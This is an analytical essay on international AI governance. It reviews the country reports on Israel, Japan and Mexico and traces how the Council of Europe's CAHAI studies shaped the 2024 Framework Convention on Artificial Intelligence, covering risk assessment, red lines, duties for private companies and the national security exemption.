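Ienca and Vayena found six documents from Japan, one from Mexico and none from Israel. The country reports in the volume by Ben-Israel and colleagues cover all three in much more detail. Insiders wrote the reports, which makes them good sources on which rules and projects existed in 2020 and how people close to that work justified it. They are poor evidence of whether the systems worked or whom they harmed, because they rely mostly on official documents and companies' own descriptions and include little from the people affected. They also follow no common template, so they can't show whether one country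 governed AI better than another.

### Israel

Israel's prime minister launched the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems in 2018. Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania co-led it, and Leehe Friedman coordinated it. Hundreds of volunteer experts in 15 working groups drew up a national AI plan. In their chapter, the three therefore largely present proposals they helped to produce. They write in a personal capacity and say the chapter is not government policy.

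One of their examples is TIMNA, a Health Ministry platform that gives researchers and start-ups access to medical records. Applicants need approval from an ethics committee, see only the anonymised data they have asked for and have to work inside the platform. The tax authority's fraud detection project similarly starts with a few indicators and uses personal information only if they suggest a higher risk.

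The initiative's six principles are fairness, accountability, human rights, cyber and information security, safety, and a competitive market. "Towards Regulation of AI Systems" describes the last one as unusual in AI ethics but defends it on the grounds that society benefits more from AI if small companies can also get the data they need. The ethics working group noticed that privacy can conflict with fairness, because a system may serve a group worse if its members withhold their data.

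The regulatory approach is to intervene only as much as an adequate level of ethics requires, and to match the type of rule to the risk. Legislation suits medium and high risks, and professional standards low and medium ones. The working group recommends self-regulation for low risks, but also for high risks where technology moves too fast for legislators. Recommending it for high risks is hard to reconcile with Ienca and Vayena's warning. The group's table lists the lack of a reliable enforcement mechanism as a weakness of self-regulation, and that weakness matters most when the risk is high.

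The group designed a risk assessment tool to support self-regulation. Developers first answer seven questions, including ones about potential harm to individuals and the diversity of their team. They then fill in a map with ethical principles on one side and stages of development on the other, marking where past AI systems went wrong. A cell with three or more cases counts as a high-frequency problem.

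The sample map uses ten cases and ignores the severity of harm. In its safety row, a video game whose computer-controlled players acquired unbeatable weapons counts as much as the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian. The group acknowledges this limitation and says a more sophisticated version could include severity. Organisations also choose their own cases, so a careless or self-interested choice could make a risky product look safe.

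Israel still had no general AI law in 2025 and relied on a December 2023 policy that leaves most regulation to the authorities for each sector.

### Japan

Arisa Ema and Hideaki Shiroyama of the University of Tokyo adapted their chapter from a Japanese book. Their chapter is the only one of the three country reports with a systematic survey. They searched 19 government white papers and reports, all available by December 2017, for 13 terms such as "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "drones", then sorted the matching passages by whether they dealt with uses, problems or policies.

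Only one document, the science ministry's white paper, mentioned the ethical, legal and social issues of AI among the matters policy should address. No document mentioned artificial general intelligence. The government's vision of "Society 5.0", which would use advanced technology to solve social problems, was also abstract. Of 237 passages about it, 6% described uses or benefits and 76% described problems together with measures to address them.

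Like the automated search for ethical principles, this survey measures what officials wrote about, so it may miss work that a ministry's white paper leaves out. The researchers also searched only parts of some documents and counted one by eye because its file was faulty. Still, the finding supports their main criticism, that Japan had promoted AI principles at the G7, the OECD and the G20 but ministries at home had not fully taken up the same discussion.

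Ema and Shiroyama are more critical of their own country than the other authors are of theirs. They write that Japan had too little data to assess AI's effects, few non-profit organisations to take part in the debate, and no clear separation between assessing a technology and promoting it. They add that Japanese universities published little of their work on AI and society in English, which may be another reason Ienca and Vayena found so few documents.

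The country report on Japan favours cooperation between government, industry, researchers and the public, with regulatory sandboxes in fields such as health and transport. It does not propose a general AI law. Japan's parliament passed one in May 2025, but it mainly promotes AI development and contains no fines for companies.

### Mexico

Jorge Cerdio, a law professor at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México, had no systematic source, so he combined academic papers, government announcements and information about start-ups, much of it from the companies' own websites. His report lists a wide range of AI uses, from earthquake alerts to a model that predicts whether a tenant will stop paying rent, but he couldn't independently test most of the claims about them.

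Cerdio writes that in June 2020 Mexico's finance ministry announced criminal charges against 8,212 taxpayers, after the tax authority had used AI to find fraudulent receipts. He puts the value of the operations at about 55 trillion pesos, which is almost certainly wrong because it is roughly twice the country's annual economic output. The tax authority may well have used AI this way, but the report is not reliable evidence of how much fraud it found.

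His most important legal example is the finance ministry's Financial Intelligence Unit, which uses machine learning against money laundering and corruption. According to Cerdio, prosecutors treat its results as hard evidence, and an AI system's conclusions have been admitted in criminal investigations. He calls this a notable precedent for Latin America. In describing the unit, he does not explain how a defendant could challenge such a conclusion, which was one of Muller's main concerns about fair trials.

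Mexico had no federal or state AI legislation in 2020. General rules still applied, including constitutional data protection and a financial technology law that regulates services whatever technology they use. The data protection authority, INAI, could investigate and punish violations, but nobody had yet brought it a case about AI. This could mean there were few violations, or that people did not know an AI system had used their data.

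Cerdio thinks the light regulation may have helped AI businesses grow. He also reports a general view among innovators that Mexico needs rules for AI, based on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A 2018 online survey by a coalition called IA2030 drew 1,585 responses. Nearly 90% of the Mexican responses came from three parts of the country, and Cerdio accepts that the survey's results can't be generalised. Mexico still had no general federal AI law in 2025, and in March of that year a government ministry took over data protection from INAI.

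## From the studies to the Feasibility Study and the Framework Convention

CAHAI had received the three expert studies as separate documents by July 2020, and its drafters worked with them that autumn while preparing the Feasibility Study. The bound compilation appeared on 15 December, two days before CAHAI adopted the Feasibility Study, and so came too late to influence it. Some of the experts' proposals have counterparts in the Framework Convention of 2024, mostly in a weaker form.

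### Drafting in the autumn of 2020

The Policy Development Group first met on 21 and 22 September 2020, so it had less than three months for its work. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), it divided the chapters among sub-groups, which were to produce a first draft by mid-October. The group discussed Muller's study for the chapter on risks and the other two studies for the chapter on existing rules.

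Members broadly supported the findings of all three. They specifically endorsed Mantelero's combination of a binding instrument with non-binding rules for each sector. A few delegations thought existing treaties could be enough, and wanted the Feasibility Study to identify the gaps, "if any", and justify a new instrument.

The chapter plan changed little between September and December, except for the chapter on risks, which was originally supposed to cover "green" and "red" areas of AI use. Experts pointed out that a use could be harmless in one context and dangerous in another, and the group did not finish discussing whether to have red lines. The adopted version instead has a section on a "contextual and risk-based approach".

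Another chapter, "Main conclusions of the multi-stakeholder consultations", contains no conclusions because the consultation was not due until 2021. CAHAI therefore stated its preference for a legal framework before consulting anyone other than its own members, participants and observers.

### Where CAHAI used the studies

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) has 197 footnotes, and 11 of them cite the expert studies, always as separate committee documents. Seven cite Muller, four cite Mantelero, and two cite Ienca and Vayena. Two of these footnotes cite both Muller and Mantelero. No footnote cites the reports on Israel, Japan and Mexico. For national policies, CAHAI relied on its own online consultation, which found AI strategies in 30 member states but AI-specific laws in only four.

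Muller probably had more influence than the footnotes suggest. The chapter on risks covers the rights in much the same order as her study. It also repeats her point that no sound evidence supports reading emotions from faces, and cites the same 2019 review without crediting her.

CAHAI derived its nine principles for a legal framework from Ienca and Vayena's list and from its own discussions. It does not seem to have chosen them by how many guidelines mentioned each one. Human dignity is among the nine although few guidelines mentioned it, and CAHAI added democracy and the rule of law, which were not on the list. It also repeated the finding that guidelines from member states emphasized solidarity more, without mentioning that only ten of the reviewed documents contained that principle.

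### The gaps CAHAI found

CAHAI concluded that there was "no legal vacuum", since human rights treaties apply whatever technology someone uses. But it found several gaps:

- Existing rights are very general. The right to a fair trial, for example, does not explicitly include a right to examine and challenge evidence from an AI system, so judges may differ on whether it does.
- Existing law does not explicitly secure human oversight, technical robustness, or transparency and explanations where a system uses no personal data.
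- Developers and users have too few duties to make sure that their systems work and that their staff are qualified.
- People can go to court over their own rights, but remedies for damage to elections or other institutions are underdeveloped.
- Without common international rules, companies face uncertainty and cross-border trade in AI may suffer.

CAHAI cited both Muller and Mantelero for the first two gaps. It put more weight on the shortcomings of existing treaties than Mantelero had.

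The evidence for these gaps is mostly legal reasoning, with little experience from court cases. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI, and CAHAI knew of no relevant case pending. CAHAI also thought the Court might well read some of the missing protections into existing rights. The case for a new treaty therefore rested partly on a prediction that judges would adapt the law too slowly or unevenly. This prediction was reasonable, but it did not fully resolve some delegations' doubts about the need for a treaty.

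### The options

CAHAI compared several ways of filling the gaps:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights | Recognises rights without waiting for a suitable court case | Unsuited to detailed duties, and adds to the Court's heavy caseload |
| Updating treaties such as Convention 108+ | Existing supervisory authorities could enforce it | Each treaty covers only some of the problems |
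| New convention | Can give people specific rights and create legal certainty | Too much detail could deter governments or hold back innovation |
| New framework convention | Sets broad principles and leaves details to later protocols | People usually can't invoke it directly until their state passes laws |
| Soft law | Quick to adopt and revise | No effective enforcement |

CAHAI expected a combination of instruments to work best. A convention or framework convention would contain the common principles, and binding or non-binding sectoral instruments would add details. In its final recommendation, CAHAI was more cautious, saying only that the framework "could include" a binding instrument.

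### From the options to a treaty

A year later CAHAI took a firmer position. At its plenary of 30 November to 2 December 2021, after holding the public consultation, it adopted the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022). In it, CAHAI wrote that the framework "should take the form of a legally binding transversal instrument" ("transversal" here means "horizontal").

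The Committee of Ministers took note of this paper and instructed CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), to draft a framework convention. The European Union joined the negotiations, as did 11 observer states (including Israel, Japan and Mexico) and 68 representatives of civil society and industry. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

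In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) lists the AI instruments that negotiators took into account. They include texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the European Union, but not the compilation or the Feasibility Study. The documents connect the expert studies to the Feasibility Study, and CAHAI's 2021 paper to the decision to negotiate, but they do not show that any particular article of the treaty came from Muller, Mantelero, or Ienca and Vayena. Other bodies were making similar proposals, so a resemblance between a study and an article is weak evidence of influence.

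### A binding framework with sectoral additions

This proposal was the best preserved in the later texts. The Policy Development Group's endorsement shows that CAHAI used Mantelero's study here, but the study was not the only source. CAHAI had already favoured a horizontal framework in its progress report, and in October 2020 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly recommended a binding instrument, possibly a convention.

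The preamble of the Framework Convention refers to the treaty's "framework character" and says that "further instruments" may supplement it. It does not require any, so the sectoral part of the proposal depends on later decisions.

The treaty is also less specific than CAHAI had wanted. Article 7, for instance, requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy", without saying which measures. According to the explanatory report, "maintain" means that a state can rely on existing laws if they meet the obligation.

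The negotiators dropped the idea of new human rights. CAHAI's Feasibility Study had cited Muller's list of possible new rights when discussing a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights, and in 2021 CAHAI still favoured including some "direct, concrete and positive rights" of individuals. The explanatory report says the treaty is not intended to create new human rights and describes it as a way of applying existing obligations to AI. This approach is much closer to Mantelero's than to Muller's second stage.

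### Impact assessment and HUDERIA

Muller had proposed making impact assessment a legal duty. The Policy Development Group called a method for assessing human rights impacts "of utmost importance", and CAHAI recommended assessment before and during a system's use.

For this recommendation, the Feasibility Study cites the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, the Committee of Ministers' 2020 recommendation on algorithms and the Council of Europe's 2019 guidelines on AI and data protection, but not Muller. Mantelero's earlier work on the 2019 guidelines may therefore have influenced this recommendation more than his chapter in the compilation did.

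In its 2021 paper, CAHAI gave the assessment a name, HUDERIA, short for "Human Rights, Democracy and Rule of Law Impact Assessment". Every AI system would undergo a short initial review, and only those with clear signs of risk would need the full assessment, in four steps:

1. Identify the relevant risks.
2. Assess how likely and how severe the effects are.
3. Work out who is responsible for managing them.
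4. Choose measures to reduce them, and keep evaluating.

HUDERIA was not meant to weigh harms against benefits. A later stage would decide whether a legitimate aim could justify the remaining interference with rights. CAHAI expected effects on democracy and the rule of law to be harder to assess than effects on human rights, where the obligations are clearer. It suggested using restrictions on rights as a partial indicator of these effects. For example, a system that discourages people from demonstrating probably also harms democracy.

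CAHAI wanted the treaty to provide for risk assessment but recommended a non-binding model for carrying it out. Britain's Alan Turing Institute supported this work with a detailed proposal, *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022).

The treaty follows the same division. Article 16 requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and to document and monitor them. It does not mention HUDERIA. CAI adopted the HUDERIA methodology separately in November 2024, as guidance that states may use or replace with their own. The methodology covers an analysis of the system's context, consultation with affected people, the assessment itself and a plan for reducing harm.

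The general duty to assess risks therefore became binding, but states do not have to use the common method. A state can meet its obligation with a thorough procedure or a fairly light one, so results from different countries may be hard to compare.

### Red lines

The proposal for red lines was cut back more than any other between the studies and the treaty. Muller had listed six candidates. In the Feasibility Study, CAHAI gave a shorter list of possible examples: remote biometric recognition and other tracking that could lead to mass surveillance or social scoring, and covert manipulation of individuals. CAHAI left out her broadest entry, human-AI interfaces. The two lists overlap, but the passage cites a paper on international cooperation rather than her study, so the overlap doesn't show that CAHAI used her list.

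By 2021 the conditions were stricter. CAHAI wanted the treaty to allow a ban or moratorium only where there was objective evidence of an unacceptable risk and no equally effective alternative. States would also need a procedure for lifting the ban if the risk fell. CAHAI mentioned social scoring for access to essential services and some systems that infer characteristics or emotions from biometric data as examples that might need attention. It no longer included covert manipulation in its examples.

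The treaty contains no list of prohibited uses. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so a government could carry out the assessment without banning anything.

CAHAI had also suggested that bans might extend to research on the most dangerous systems. Article 3 of the treaty instead exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

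The arguments for this outcome are that a fixed list could become outdated and that governments with very different surveillance laws would have struggled to agree on one. But CAHAI argued for international red lines on the grounds that they would stop countries from gaining a competitive advantage by allowing harmful uses. National assessments do not achieve this, because each government can still allow uses that others ban.

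### Duties for private companies

Muller's proposal to bind companies to human rights by law has the clearest documented use of any specific proposal. In the Feasibility Study, CAHAI cited the relevant page of her study and wrote that such a legal structure "may be appropriate", especially where commercial and individual interests diverge.

CAHAI went further in 2021 and recommended that the treaty's fundamental principles apply to all AI systems, whether the actor was public or private. The negotiators dropped this equal treatment. Under Article 3 of the Framework Convention, parties must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts" in line with the treaty's purpose. Each party declares whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by "other appropriate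 measures".

If a welfare office hires a company to score applicants for benefits, the Framework Convention's obligations cover that system directly. When a bank uses similar software to score loan applicants, the state must still address the risks, but it can do so by means other than applying those obligations.

A committee of the Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) was satisfied that the draft treaty reflected most of the Assembly's ethical principles, but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. It wanted member states, when ratifying the treaty, to apply it in full to companies. In *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group, described the difference as a potential loophole. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that unclear duties for companies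 make the law less predictable, a serious problem given the private sector's large part in developing AI.

In a proposal published by EU Monitor, the European Commission answers that parties still have an obligation and can choose only how to meet it. The Commission also attached a draft declaration committing the European Union to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies through the AI Act and other EU law. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova emphasises that the treaty's coverage of public and private actors must be understood in the context of its negotiation as an international treaty within the Council of Europe.

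The Commission is right that the treaty does not exempt companies, but its reply is most convincing for the European Union, which already has detailed legislation. In a country with few AI rules, "other appropriate measures" could mean very little, and CAHAI had wanted common minimum standards partly to avoid such differences between countries.

The Council of Europe (2026) has since signed a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI. Such cooperation may be useful, but companies cannot become parties to the treaty, so their binding duties still depend on national or EU law.

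### The national security exemption

CAHAI's Feasibility Study treated national security as a possible reason for limiting rights, provided that the limits were lawful and necessary in a democratic society. In 2021 CAHAI left open whether the treaty should cover national security. National defence was never a realistic subject for the treaty, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it.

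Under Article 3, a party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests. These activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations, and respect democratic institutions.

Opinio Juris criticises this as a "blanket exemption" that applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity. However, the article quotes the provision as covering "national interests", while the treaty uses the narrower phrase "national security interests". The Commission replies that international human rights law still applies to the exempted activities.

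The strength of the reply depends on the country. Members of the Council of Europe remain subject to the European Convention on Human Rights, and people can still take surveillance cases to its court. Israel, Japan and Mexico are outside that system and have other human rights obligations. In all of these countries, the exemption removes the treaty's additional duties, such as documenting and monitoring AI risks. Those duties could matter a lot for secret systems, which few people can challenge.

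### Signatures and entry into force

The European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel were among those that signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. Japan signed in February 2025, despite its earlier advice against binding rules. The treaty lets parties choose their measures for companies, which may have made it easier for Japan to accept. Mexico had not signed by mid-2025.

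The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it. Signing alone does not make it binding. No signatory had ratified it by mid-2025. CAHAI had warned in the Feasibility Study that governments can vote for a convention, and even sign it, without any obligation to ratify it.
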